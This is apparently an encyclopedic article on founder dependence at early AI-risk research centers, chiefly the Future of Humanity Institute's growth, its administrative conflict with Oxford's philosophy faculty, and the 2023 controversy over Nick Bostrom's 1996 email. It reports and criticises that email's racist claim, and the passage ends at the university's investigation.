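# Founder dependence and leadership succession at the early AI-risk research centers

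## The centers, their founders and the terms of the comparison

AI-risk research centers are university groups that study how artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction, and what might prevent it. The first opened at Oxford in 2005. Cambridge and the University of California, Berkeley followed between 2012 and 2016. Each began around one or more prominent people: the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford; the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn at Cambridge; and the computer scientist Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

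There was a practical reason for this. Academic funders like research with prestige, a track record and a clear home discipline. Anders Sandberg, a long-time member of the Oxford group, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the group began with none of these. A respected founder could supply some of what the subject lacked. The drawback was founder dependence, which is the extent to which a center relies on one founder for its leadership, money, research agenda, dealings with the university and public reputation. A center that relies on one person for all of these may be in trouble at succession, when its top post passes to someone else, whether or not the change was planned.

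Of the four main centers, one closed in 2024, two have changed directors, and Russell still leads the fourth. Two further institutes that began at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Global Priorities Institute, serve as comparisons. The founders could explain these different outcomes, but so could the centers' different kinds of funding.

### The four centers

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years. Its early funding came from James Martin, a donor who took a special interest in its work, through the Oxford school named after him. Sandberg puts the amount at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. For the first few years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. Its host, meaning the part of a university that employs a center's staff and administers its money, was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. According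 to its closing statement, the institute closed on April 16, 2024, after the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff contracts.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge was founded by Price, Tallinn and Rees. Price met Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, by chance, and Tallinn told him that in pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price then introduced Tallinn to Rees, according to the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement of the plan. The university's *Existential Risk*, a case study for Britain's national research assessment, dates the founding to November 2012, but the center then had neither premises nor long-term funding. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities became its host in 2013. A seed donation from Tallinn paid for the first activities and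 for part of the time of an acting manager on loan from FHI, who described this period in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*.

Price was also the founding director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, announced in December 2015 (University of Cambridge, 2015). The Leverhulme Trust, a charity that funds research in many fields, gave £10 million for ten years' work after a competition that produced four new centers. CSER and its host both played pivotal parts in the bid, according to *Pioneering intelligent futures* (Trinity College, Cambridge). The new center is on the arts and humanities side of the university and opened on October 19, 2016, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley (University of Cambridge, 2016).

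Russell, a UC Berkeley professor since 1986 and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the university in 2016. On August 29 of that year, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced its launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) lists seven other researchers who would take part, three at Berkeley and the rest at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Much of the proposed research concerned value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually value.

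### How a university center works

A center is usually part of its university in law, even though it has its own name, website and director. The University of Sheffield's *Authorised signatories* states that every contract is with the university as a legal entity, and that only staff whom the finance director has authorized may sign. At Oxford, four officers can sign research contracts: the vice-chancellor, the registrar, the chief financial officer and the executive director of research services. They may delegate the power, but no center director appears on the university's list. The central team that does most of this work negotiates and signs about 7,000 contracts a year, according to the University of Oxford's *Job Description* for one of its administrators.

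The University of California has much the same arrangements. Its *Requirement to Submit Proposals and to Receive Awards for Grants and Contracts* (1994) obliges anyone on the payroll to apply for outside money through the local grants office, and the award goes to the Regents, the university's governing board. A chancellor can make exceptions case by case. A founder who persuades a donor to give millions may therefore still need the host's cooperation to receive the money, advertise a job or extend a contract.

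Employment contracts matter as much as grants. The University of Oxford's *Contract type* reserves permanent posts for work that is funded by general university income and that the department will want to keep. A research post that depends on a time-limited outside grant, with no expectation that the work will outlast it, normally gets a fixed-term contract ending with the grant. A third option, the open-ended contract for externally funded work, requires a reasonable prospect of continued funding and work that is central to the department's plans. The second condition is hard to meet for a center whose subject is at the edge of its host's discipline. After four years of continuous service, a fixed-term employee may become permanent by law unless the university can justify another fixed term.

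The University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* requires the department and the line manager to consider whether a post is still needed at least four months before the contract ends. If they find no alternative to letting it expire, a letter confirms the expiry a month before the end date.

FHI had its own reason to like short contracts. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford is close to impossible, so contracts of two or three years let the institute take chances on unusual people. It extended perhaps 30% of these contracts. That seems a sensible way to hire for a strange new field, but it also meant that Oxford could end the institute by letting the contracts lapse.

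Many centers divide the top job in two. The academic director is a senior scholar who answers for the research, often part-time and without pay for the role, while the executive director runs the center day to day. (An interim director holds a post temporarily while the university looks for a permanent director.) The Berggruen Institute's *Huw Price* lists Price as academic director of CSER, a role he held alongside his chair in philosophy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who came from FHI, was CSER's executive director. The Leverhulme Centre began with a similar division. Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking hailed a new AI research centre* described Price as its leader and Stephen Cave, who ran it day to day, as its director.

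Funders' rules encourage the split. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Research Centres Briefing* (2026) warns applicants that, going by earlier rounds, the Leverhulme Trust will pay to replace up to a third of a leader's time for three years, although a center may run for ten. The university has to cover the rest. The University of California Regents' *Regents Policy 2307* (1993) normally puts a tenured professor in charge of an "organized research unit", its formal category for such groups, and gives the unit no faculty posts of its own. A chancellor may also approve a center outside this category, on terms set for it. A tenured director therefore still has a job if the center fails, but most researchers on grant money do not.

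### Closure, drift and stability

A center has closed when it or its host publicly states that it has ended, or when it no longer has staff and a program of work under its own name. FHI clearly meets this definition because it has a dated closing statement. A group that leaves its host to become a separate organization (a spin-off) has not closed, and neither has a center that joins a larger institute but keeps its own name and program. The latter rule applies to CSER and the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge, which have both belonged to a new Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023.

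Drift is a lasting shift in a center's work away from its founding purpose. The evidence comes from comparing the founding announcement with later mission statements, research themes and publications. The shift must last at least two years, so that one odd grant does not count. A new name alone is not enough. The University of California's *Research Units* distinguishes two kinds of name change in its rules for units that span several campuses. A "simple" change gets a light review, while one that signals a fundamental change in the unit's nature will most likely go through a review like that for a new unit.

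Sandberg traced FHI's statement of purpose through archived copies of its website. In 2005 the aim was to understand humanity's long-term prospects. By 2008 it was to bring scholarship to bear on "big picture questions for humanity", and by 2017 to explore how to ensure "a long flourishing future". Sandberg judges that the goals stayed fairly clear throughout, and the wording supports this. Over the same period, the institute's main work moved from the ethics of human enhancement to AI. This probably doesn't count as drift, because the 2005 statement covered future technologies in general. But it is almost impossible to drift from a purpose that broad, so any definition of drift will be somewhat stricter on centers with a narrow purpose, such as CHAI.

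A center is stable if it is still open in December 2026 and has not drifted. A change of director does not count against it. If stability required keeping the founder, founder dependence would "predict" stability by definition and the comparison would be worthless. The test is lenient, because a center that loses half its staff can still pass it.

### Scoring founder dependence

Each center gets one point for every "yes" to these questions, for a total between zero and five.

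1. Has nobody but the founder held the top post? Where a center has two directors, the top post is the academic director's.
2. Does nobody else have authority to deal with the host? Since directors rarely have the power to sign for a university, this is a practical matter. An executive or deputy director with the standing to negotiate over jobs, money and space makes the answer "no".
3. Do the main grants depend on the founder? The answer is "yes" if the funder made the founder's leadership a condition, or gave it as a leading reason for the grant.
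4. Is the agenda chiefly the founder's? The evidence is the center's program, read beside the founder's own books and papers.
5. Does the public know the center by the founder's name? The evidence is how the press introduced it. Famous supporters do not count: Stephen Hawking got the headlines when the Leverhulme Centre opened, but did not found it.

When a center has several founders, the questions apply to each founder separately, and the center's score is the highest individual total. Otherwise, Tallinn's money and Price's post would count toward one score, even though they reflect dependence on two different people.

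A named leader alone should not earn a point on the third question, because almost every research grant names one. Open Philanthropy went further in 2016, when it wrote that Russell seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, and that supporting his work in general was likely to be beneficial. The Leverhulme Trust requires each of its research centers to have a named director who provides "intellectual and organisational leadership", according to the University of Cambridge's *Restricted Call* to would-be applicants. Different kinds of funder can tie their money to a person, so the score has to stay separate from the source of the money.

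The fourth question is the most subjective of the five, and reasonable people could answer it differently for the same center. The equal weights are also arbitrary, since being the only person who can deal with the host may well matter far more than being famous. With six cases, the scores can do little more than put the centers in a rough order and show where a pattern fails.

The scores describe each center at the end of 2019, to limit the effect of its later decline or survival on them. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds, and researchers left. If FHI had been scored in 2023, with fewer people around its founder, it might have been rated more dependent on him, when part of that dependence was an effect of the decline. Similarly, a center that survived long enough to appoint a second director would look less dependent because it had survived.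 The Centre for the Governance of AI was still part of FHI in 2019, so its score dates from its independence in 2021 and is more exposed to this error.

Using an early date does not fully remove hindsight. Somebody who knows that FHI closed can still choose questions on which it would score badly, and much of the detail about FHI comes from a history that Sandberg, a member, wrote after it closed. Documents from before 2020 deserve more weight in the scoring where they exist.

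### Four classes of money

The first class of funder is the aligned funder, which gives because it shares a center's concern with AI or existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential). Open Philanthropy is the main example. The second class is the founder's own money, such as Tallinn's seed donation to CSER. The third is general academic funders, such as the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council, which support research in many fields competitively. The last class, university money and fees, covers endowment, student fees and permanent university posts.

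Each center belongs to the class of funder that had awarded it the most money by its scoring date, including money it had not yet spent. FHI's class depends on the date. According to Sandberg's figures, 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from private donors and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company interested in the weaknesses of catastrophe models. Amlin fits none of the four classes well, and Martin's money is hard to place because he shared the institute's outlook but gave through a university school. Open Philanthropy then awarded FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, more than three times the total from those earlier sources. By the end of 2019, FHI plainly belonged in the aligned-funder class.

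Most of these centers depended on fixed-term grants of varying length. CHAI's launch grant ran for five years and the Leverhulme Centre's for ten. A center could fail simply because its grant ran out, whatever kind of funder had given it.

Two pairs of centers are especially useful for separating the explanations. FHI and CHAI had the same main funder and were each run by a single founder, but at different universities. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre shared a university and a founder, Price, but started with different types of funding. FHI has closed and CHAI has not, so the type of funding cannot be the whole explanation. If FHI and CHAI also have similar scores for founder dependence, that cannot be the whole explanation either, and the host university is the obvious factor to examine next.

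## The Future of Humanity Institute under Nick Bostrom, 2005 to 2022

Bostrom was FHI's only director, and for most of the institute's life this served it well. FHI began with three years of funding but lasted almost nineteen years, grew from four people to about 40, and helped make AI risk a respectable research subject. But in 2020 it lost its freedom to hire and raise money, and by June 2022 it had shrunk back to its 2017 size.

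Most of what outsiders know about this comes from people who worked at FHI. The fullest accounts are Sandberg's final report and a long article by the journalist Tom Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Ough interviewed Bostrom and several former staff. The chair of the Faculty of Philosophy declined to comment, and the university answered detailed questions by repeating the short statement it had issued when FHI closed. The faculty's side is therefore mostly missing, and the best substitute is the self-criticism of FHI's own people.

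### From one grant to the next

FHI found new funding to continue after its first grant. The Oxford Martin School extended that grant several times, then gave another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014 for work on long-range technological change. A private donor added £225,000. Sandberg also lists £0.9 million from Amlin between 2013 and 2016 and £760,000 from a small number of individuals before 2016. Together with the school's first £1.3 million, this came to a little over £4 million in eleven years, which paid for a small institute.

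Some of FHI's early funding required work it would not have chosen. Its first major project was part of ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Staff did the work the EU was paying for and kept some time for the questions they cared about more. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books, a remarkable amount for such a small staff. Sandberg concedes that a fair share of this work may have served the grants more than the mission. An FHI member whom he quotes said that without unrestricted donations the institute had to chase academic grants, and that potential donors might then hold the less relevant papers against it.

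These obligations had the benefit, easy to miss at the time, of making FHI produce things that an Oxford philosopher could recognize as work. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which constrained its choices but also gave them some part in it. FHI also had protection from other parts of Oxford. It grew up inside and alongside the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had overlapping interests, and the Martin School worked across Oxford's faculties and colleges. The school's funding ended in 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018). After that, FHI had far more money. It may also have had fewer allies to protect it from its host, although this is a guess from the dates.

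FHI's funding grew after *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom's bestseller on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. In 2015 FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit making its first round of grants. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty, which showed that FHI could also win money from a general academic funder.

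Open Philanthropy soon gave far more than either. Its 2018 award was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford University's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* describes a gift of "up to" £13.3 million, though the figure is usually given without that qualification. Open Philanthropy committed only £6 million up front, and the rest depended on hiring.

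Open Philanthropy intended the money for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, which is FHI's name for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. The largest parts would pay for a training program under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and help FHI attract and keep people in biosecurity and AI governance.

### The director behind two doors

As a manager, Bostrom tried to find exceptional people and keep distractions to a minimum. He told Ough that he thought of them as jewels, and of the institute as a setting that would let them shine. Researchers did not have to teach, and the pressure to publish in conventional journals eased over the years. FHI held very few planning meetings. Most meetings were for discussing ideas, and many of those were informal.

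Ough calls this protective layer a "carapace" and describes a second one around Bostrom, who usually arrived in the afternoon and worked into the small hours. Tanya Singh, who spent five years in senior operations jobs and was at times his executive assistant, remembers knocking on his door only seven or eight times. By all accounts, Ough writes, Bostrom spent little time maintaining relations with the Faculty of Philosophy. Nobody has estimated the hours, but Cotton-Barratt made much the same complaint in writing in 2021, well before the institute closed, which is a good reason to believe it.

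FHI still needed people to deal with the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later CSER's executive director, was one of its administrators in the early 2010s. Andrew Snyder-Beattie spent weekends clearing his inbox. Carrick Flynn arrived with a Yale law degree and volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks, and Singh worked 21- or 22-hour days for weeks at a time. In Sandberg's report, Bostrom praises their "heroic efforts". Flynn, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum as carrickflynn, confirms the hours but has mixed feelings about the praise. He writes that the sacrifices some of these people made later harmed their health, their family lives and sometimes their careers. The staff's dedication was admirable, but an institute that needs 22-hour days to function within its university is already in serious difficulty.

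Bostrom also delegated much of the research. FHI members could start their own groups and run them with wide autonomy. By 2019 these included a biosecurity team and the AI governance program that Allan Dafoe set up in 2017, which grew into FHI's largest group. Cotton-Barratt's Research Scholars Programme, launched in 2018, gave promising young researchers two years at the institute to find a research direction. A separate scheme funded Oxford doctoral students in subjects ranging from law to zoology.

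Still, Cotton-Barratt called Bostrom a bad delegator, and Sandberg lists delegation among the things FHI somewhat failed at as it grew. A possible explanation is that Bostrom handed off tasks and topics but kept the decisions about FHI as a whole. The organization had few managers between the director and the individual groups. When a problem needed someone with authority to settle it with the faculty, Bostrom was the only obvious person, and he was working on something else.

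Based on its position at the end of 2019, FHI earns four of the five points for founder dependence, though two are debatable. Bostrom had always held the top post, and the press knew the institute through him. *The New Yorker*, for example, covered its offices in a profile of Bostrom. The agenda was still chiefly his, since FHI's turn toward AI grew out of a single chapter of a book he was writing on existential risk, but other people now led much of the work. The point for dealings with the host is the most debatable, because administrators talked to the faculty constantly, though none of them seems to have had the standing of an executive director. FHI does not earn the point for money, because the largest parts of the 2018 award supported programs that others ran.

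### From 40 staff to a hiring freeze

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, with around 40 staff and a changing group of interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg's floor plan from October 2019 shows what he calls "the point of maximal density". By then FHI was larger than the faculty that housed it, according to Ough, and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Each new employee needed a contract, a place on Oxford's pay scale and perhaps a visa, all of which the philosophy faculty's administrators had to handle.

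Several FHI staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson chose not to comment. The staff may be right about the timing, but the Open Philanthropy award, announced that October, committed FHI to a burst of hiring, and a different chair might have faced the same overload. It would be unfair to blame one person for the deterioration on this evidence.

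Bostrom says that rules, limits and procedures increased in 2019 and 2020, and that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI then. Sandberg writes that the faculty imposed the hiring freeze that followed "starting in 2020", while Ough dates it to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Job advertisements support the later date. In *AMA*, Markus Anderljung, a project manager in the governance group, invited questions about vacancies while the institute was seeking researchers at three levels of seniority and in all its groups, with a deadline of October 19. FHI probably would not have advertised so widely if it already knew that it could not hire.

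The freeze covered new staff and new research scholars, though FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception. A second measure stopped FHI from raising funds. All the former staff whom Ough interviewed thought the purpose was to throttle the institute, though they may not have known the motive. The pandemic could explain the hiring freeze, since many universities stopped hiring in 2020 to save money, but it does not explain the fundraising ban well, because a university that is short of money has little reason to prevent one of its centers from raising more.

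The administrative difficulties stopped the expansion of a COVID-19 forecasting project that Jan Kulveit led at FHI. The project forecast the spread of the virus during the first wave and reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. But part of the money was for software engineers from outside the university, and the bureaucracy made the grant too difficult to accept.

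FHI then tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to make the case for greater autonomy to Oxford's vice-chancellor, the university's chief executive. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. A faculty would understandably resent such an approach, although neither the vice-chancellor's office nor the donor has publicly described it. Using a donor in this way is also risky for a center whose host must agree to accept the donor's money.

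Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. He addressed his resignation letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. Ough, who has read it, calls the tone gentle and conciliatory. Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, was reluctant to invest in communication with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. He wrote that the institute had suffered as a result.

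The letter is probably the best single piece of evidence about Bostrom's management. A senior colleague who admired him wrote it more than two years before the closure, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. Cotton-Barratt had reason to be frustrated, since the freeze had stopped new scholars from joining his program, but he did not blame the faculty alone.

Someone other than Cotton-Barratt passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", that it came from the effective altruism movement's habit of extreme openness, and that it "set us back administratively by about a year". It may have, since the faculty already thought FHI was badly run and now had a letter from one of FHI's senior staff supporting that view. But the freeze was already well under way, so the letter could have delayed a recovery without causing the decline.

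The AI governance group left in 2021 to become a separate organization, and other lead researchers and many of the junior ones went elsewhere. FHI's short contracts made a hiring freeze especially damaging. If all 40 people had been on contracts of two or three years, and FHI had extended its usual 30% or so and replaced nobody, 12 would have remained after three years. This is a worst case, since FHI could presumably have extended more contracts than usual, but an institute with permanent staff would have shrunk much more slowly.

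Singh left in June 2022. The faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. That year FHI lost the ability to update its own website, and its seminars became less frequent. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that the institute seemed to be "dying a slow death".

### Unspent money

Lack of money cannot explain any of this. Sandberg writes that much of the 2018 grant remained unspent, first because the faculty had limited capacity to handle hiring and then because of the freeze. More than half of the £13.3 million depended on hiring, so the freeze could also reduce FHI's income, and some of the money may never have reached Oxford.

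Open Philanthropy kept funding FHI after the institute had lost the ability to use its money. It recommended two further grants, together worth about £1.3 million, so that the institute could hire future research scholars. Its list of awards, *Future of Humanity Institute*, includes another $3.1 million for the scholars programs in 2021, when FHI was frozen from taking on new scholars. A separate $400,000 for administration and operations went through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. Open Philanthropy was evidently willing to help with the administrative problem directly, without passing the money through the faculty.

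In the summer of 2022 there was talk of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, becoming a new benefactor. He was planning large donations for work on the long-term future, and FHI staff were among the many people who traveled between Oxford and his base in the Bahamas. His business collapsed that fall amid fraud, which hurt the reputation of everyone associated with him. That cannot have helped FHI's standing in Oxford, but the freeze had begun about two years earlier.

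Open Philanthropy's funding may have made FHI harder for the faculty to accommodate, even though it did not leave the institute short of money. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". The EU and Amlin grants required FHI to do some work on other people's terms. Open Philanthropy shared FHI's aims and asked for much less of this work. Sandberg valued the freedom with good reason, since it let FHI expand in the directions it thought most important. But it also allowed the institute to grow well beyond the faculty's capacity while producing less of what the faculty valued.

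### The Future of Humanity Foundation

Before the freeze, FHI's leaders had started building an organization of their own outside the university. The Future of Humanity Foundation dates from March 25, 2020. Companies House's *Company Overview for Future of Humanity Foundation* lists all five directors as appointed that day: Bostrom, Singh, Tallinn, Malo Bourgon and Nick Beckstead, who had co-written policy papers at FHI. The foundation became a registered charity on November 23, 2020, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*, with Bostrom as chair.

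Its purpose was to fund research on existential risk in Britain and to support FHI. The founders set out how this would work in *Seeking a CEO for new x-risk funding charity in the UK*, an early notice for the post of chief executive. The new chief executive would get the organization registered as a charity and approved as a visa sponsor, pay out donations, and recruit contractors and staff. Candidates had to be able to attend several meetings a week in Oxford. (Inquiries went to a Gmail address in FHI's name.)

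The duties listed in the notice closely match the things that FHI found slow or impossible through the faculty, though the founders did not complain about Oxford there. A charity that could sponsor visas and employ people might have hired software engineers for a project like Kulveit's. It could not have replaced Oxford entirely, because FHI's researchers would still have been Oxford employees. The foundation also did nothing to reduce dependence on the founder, since Bostrom chaired it too.

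The Future of Humanity Foundation always operated on a much smaller scale than FHI's grants. In the year to March 31, 2022, it took in about £270,000 and spent about £73,000. The Charity Commission received those accounts on time, in January 2023, but the accounts for the next two years were both overdue in 2025. By May 2026 the foundation's reporting was 850 days late, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance Future of Humanity Foundation*. It was still on the register, and its legal objects still included supporting FHI, which had closed two years earlier. The foundation seems to have become inactive without anyone formally winding it up.

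### Who damaged relations with the faculty?

Bostrom explains this as a clash of cultures. He told Ough that philosophy faculties appoint someone to teach ancient philosophy and replace that person 40 years later, whereas FHI needed to change direction quickly. He had already described the institute's agenda as "opportunistic" in its first progress report, in April 2006. He wanted to hire fast, work with companies and nonprofits, and hold conferences without taking each plan through the university's administrative procedures.

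He had earlier been less hostile to that machinery. In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, written before the freeze, Bostrom calls Oxford a "big creaky wheel" but also finds in its "magisterial inefficiency" some hiding places where odd things can grow. He understood that FHI benefited from being part of a large, slow institution that did not supervise it closely. The arrangement suited a group of four, but a group of 40 with the largest grant in the faculty's history was bound to attract attention. A reflection quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* similarly compares FHI to a colorful fish that "grew too big for its hole" and upset the neighbors.

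Ó hÉigeartaigh puts much more of the blame on FHI. In a forum discussion that Ough quotes, he wrote that during his time there the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He has given the example of the faculty's head of administration, whom his colleagues regarded as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. After arriving in 2011, Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting the man once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, sometimes through a procedure that FHI had been ignoring, which had created considerable extra work for the administrator. Afterward the administrator worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem for a researcher's wife.

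Ó hÉigeartaigh credits Bostrom with protecting FHI's intellectual independence, even when this had real drawbacks, and does not think he should have compromised on ideas. But he faults Bostrom for being just as stubborn about matters that had little to do with that independence. In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, an institute with strange research interests should be as easy as possible to deal with in every other respect.

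The offenses that Ough describes are mostly small. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and traveled without filling in risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly charge. No single lapse of this kind would be reason to close an institute, but a small office can lose its goodwill when it has to chase dozens of them for people who think the rules are beneath them. Bostrom's tribute to his administrators in the final report contrasts their caliber with that of "the typical university administrators", an attitude that probably irritated administrators elsewhere in the university.

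Flynn, who saw the same relationship from the inside for three and a half years, writes that he divides the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh. Elsewhere he is blunter: "FHI died because Oxford killed it." His work as an administrator gave FHI its joke unit of bureaucratic effort, "the Oxford", which equals the work of reading and writing 308 emails. He needed that many to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The figure also appears in Sandberg's report and Ough's article, but all three versions go back to Flynn's experience with that single grant.

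Flynn still called Ó hÉigeartaigh one of the under-sung heroes who kept FHI alive, and asked others to take his view seriously. The two men may also be describing different stages of the same decline. Ó hÉigeartaigh's example dates from 2011, when FHI was small and one friendly meeting a month could make a big difference. Flynn was on the governance team when it started in 2017, just before the institute outgrew its host. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself has suggested that by the later years the friction may have been too entrenched for his methods to work.

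Sandberg blames FHI's troubles in its last years on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also concedes that FHI made mistakes. He writes that it "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it made several serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the university because its people misjudged how others would take their messages. These concessions deserve more weight than his complaints because he spent almost all of FHI's life there and had good reason to judge it kindly.

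Oxford has said almost nothing. In a statement to Ough, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, "after such consideration", to close FHI. It did not mention the freeze or any failing by FHI. Several important claims therefore come only from former staff: that relations worsened under the new chair, that the appeal to the vice-chancellor backfired, that bureaucracy stopped Kulveit's grant, and that the faculty meant to throttle the institute. Oxford has not publicly explained the freeze either, but there is little reason to doubt it happened, because enough people describe it and it is consistent with the fall in numbers.

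On balance, both sides were to blame. FHI seems to have created much of the early friction unnecessarily. The faculty, or the university above it, then chose an extreme remedy and has never publicly justified it. The Global Priorities Institute worked on similar questions in the same faculty and outlived FHI, which suggests that the faculty could tolerate such a center if its work looked more like conventional philosophy. Bostrom was particularly responsible because only he had the rank to repair the relationship, and he spent little time on it. An executive director with real authority might have repaired it for him.

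By 2022 relations would have been difficult for anyone to repair. A person the university consulted when reviewing FHI's position later commented in *FHI has shut down yesterday* that relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before January 2023, when a racist email Bostrom had written in 1996 came to light.

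## Bostrom's suspension and the institute's closure, 2023 to 2024

At the start of 2023, FHI had been under the faculty's hiring freeze for about two years. In 2021 it had moved to Trajan House, an office on the outskirts of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. Most of its young researchers had left, and so had Singh, who had kept it running. Bostrom and several senior colleagues remained, and the institute was still well known. That January, an email Bostrom had written as a student damaged the institute's reputation and led the university to investigate him.

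### The 1996 email and the apology

Bostrom was 23 and studying in London when he sent the email to the Extropians mailing list, an unmoderated forum about science fiction and future technologies. The thread was about offensive styles of communication. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell, quotes his message at length. He wrote that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking, and that repugnant statements appealed to him as long as they were logically correct. He gave as an example a sentence asserting that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and commented, "I like that sentence and think it is true."

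Bostrom went on to predict that people would think he disliked Black people, which he denied. He said his reading had led him to think that Black people probably had a lower average IQ, though he allowed that he might be wrong about the facts. He then used a racial slur to spell out the message of hatred that he thought most people would hear in his sentence. His conclusion was largely tactical. He wrote that this kind of bluntness might suit the mailing list, but that it worked less well with outsiders and could lead to "some personal damage".

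Bostrom therefore used the slur to illustrate what other people would hear, but he meant the claim about intelligence. Much of the later argument was about whether he had apologized for both.

Émile Torres, a former supporter turned critic of longtermism, found the email in the list's archive. Longtermism, which owes a good deal to Bostrom's work, is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Bostrom heard that the email was going to be published and published it himself, with an apology dated January 9, 2023. He does not use Twitter, so Sandberg shared the apology there for him. Ough dates the tweet to the same day, but *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* dates it to January 11.

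In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom completely repudiated what he had written, called the slur repulsive, and noted that he had apologized on the list within 24 hours. He wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his having called the sentence true. He called it deeply unfair that unequal schooling, nutrition and health care lead to unequal outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity. But on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, he wrote only that this was outside his expertise and he would leave the debate to others. He then discussed eugenics at some length, citing several of his own papers. He rejected it in the usual sense of the word but favored giving parents wide choice over genetic screening.

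The apology drew almost as much criticism as the email. The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out that he had not explicitly apologized for the claim about IQ. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the email to an older passage in which Bostrom had listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity, by which he meant that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent ones. Torres and other critics took the email and apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

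*Does EA understand how to apologize for things* made the narrower complaint that technical accuracy is the wrong standard for judging an apology. Some readers had defended Bostrom's on that basis. The complaint seems fair. Bostrom knew that Black students and colleagues would read the apology, and they would want to know whether he still believed what he had written about them. He repudiated the email but left the scientific question open, then changed the subject to bioethics.

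Sandberg defended Bostrom in public. Center for Genetics and Society's *End of the Future of Humanity* quotes his argument that "levels of offensiveness change as cultural attitudes change", and dismisses it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, FHI's neighbor in Trajan House, condemned Bostrom. Its one-paragraph statement, which Hashim posted as *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (2023), called his words "recklessly flawed and reprehensible". Even this statement divided the movement, and a commenter named Habryka objected the next morning that the centre was claiming to speak for a community it did not accurately represent. A later post linking to the statement, dated March 4, was titled "Nick Bostrom should step down as Director of FHI".

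### Investigation and suspension

A university spokesperson told Cherwell that Oxford and its Faculty of Philosophy were looking into the matter. The spokesperson did not wait for the outcome to condemn Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible". On January 13 the Faculty Board published its own statement. The board affirmed academic freedom and explained that the faculty does not moderate its members' opinions, but it rejected the views expressed in both the email and the apology. The board's chair sent the same text to every philosophy student, with advice on where to find support.

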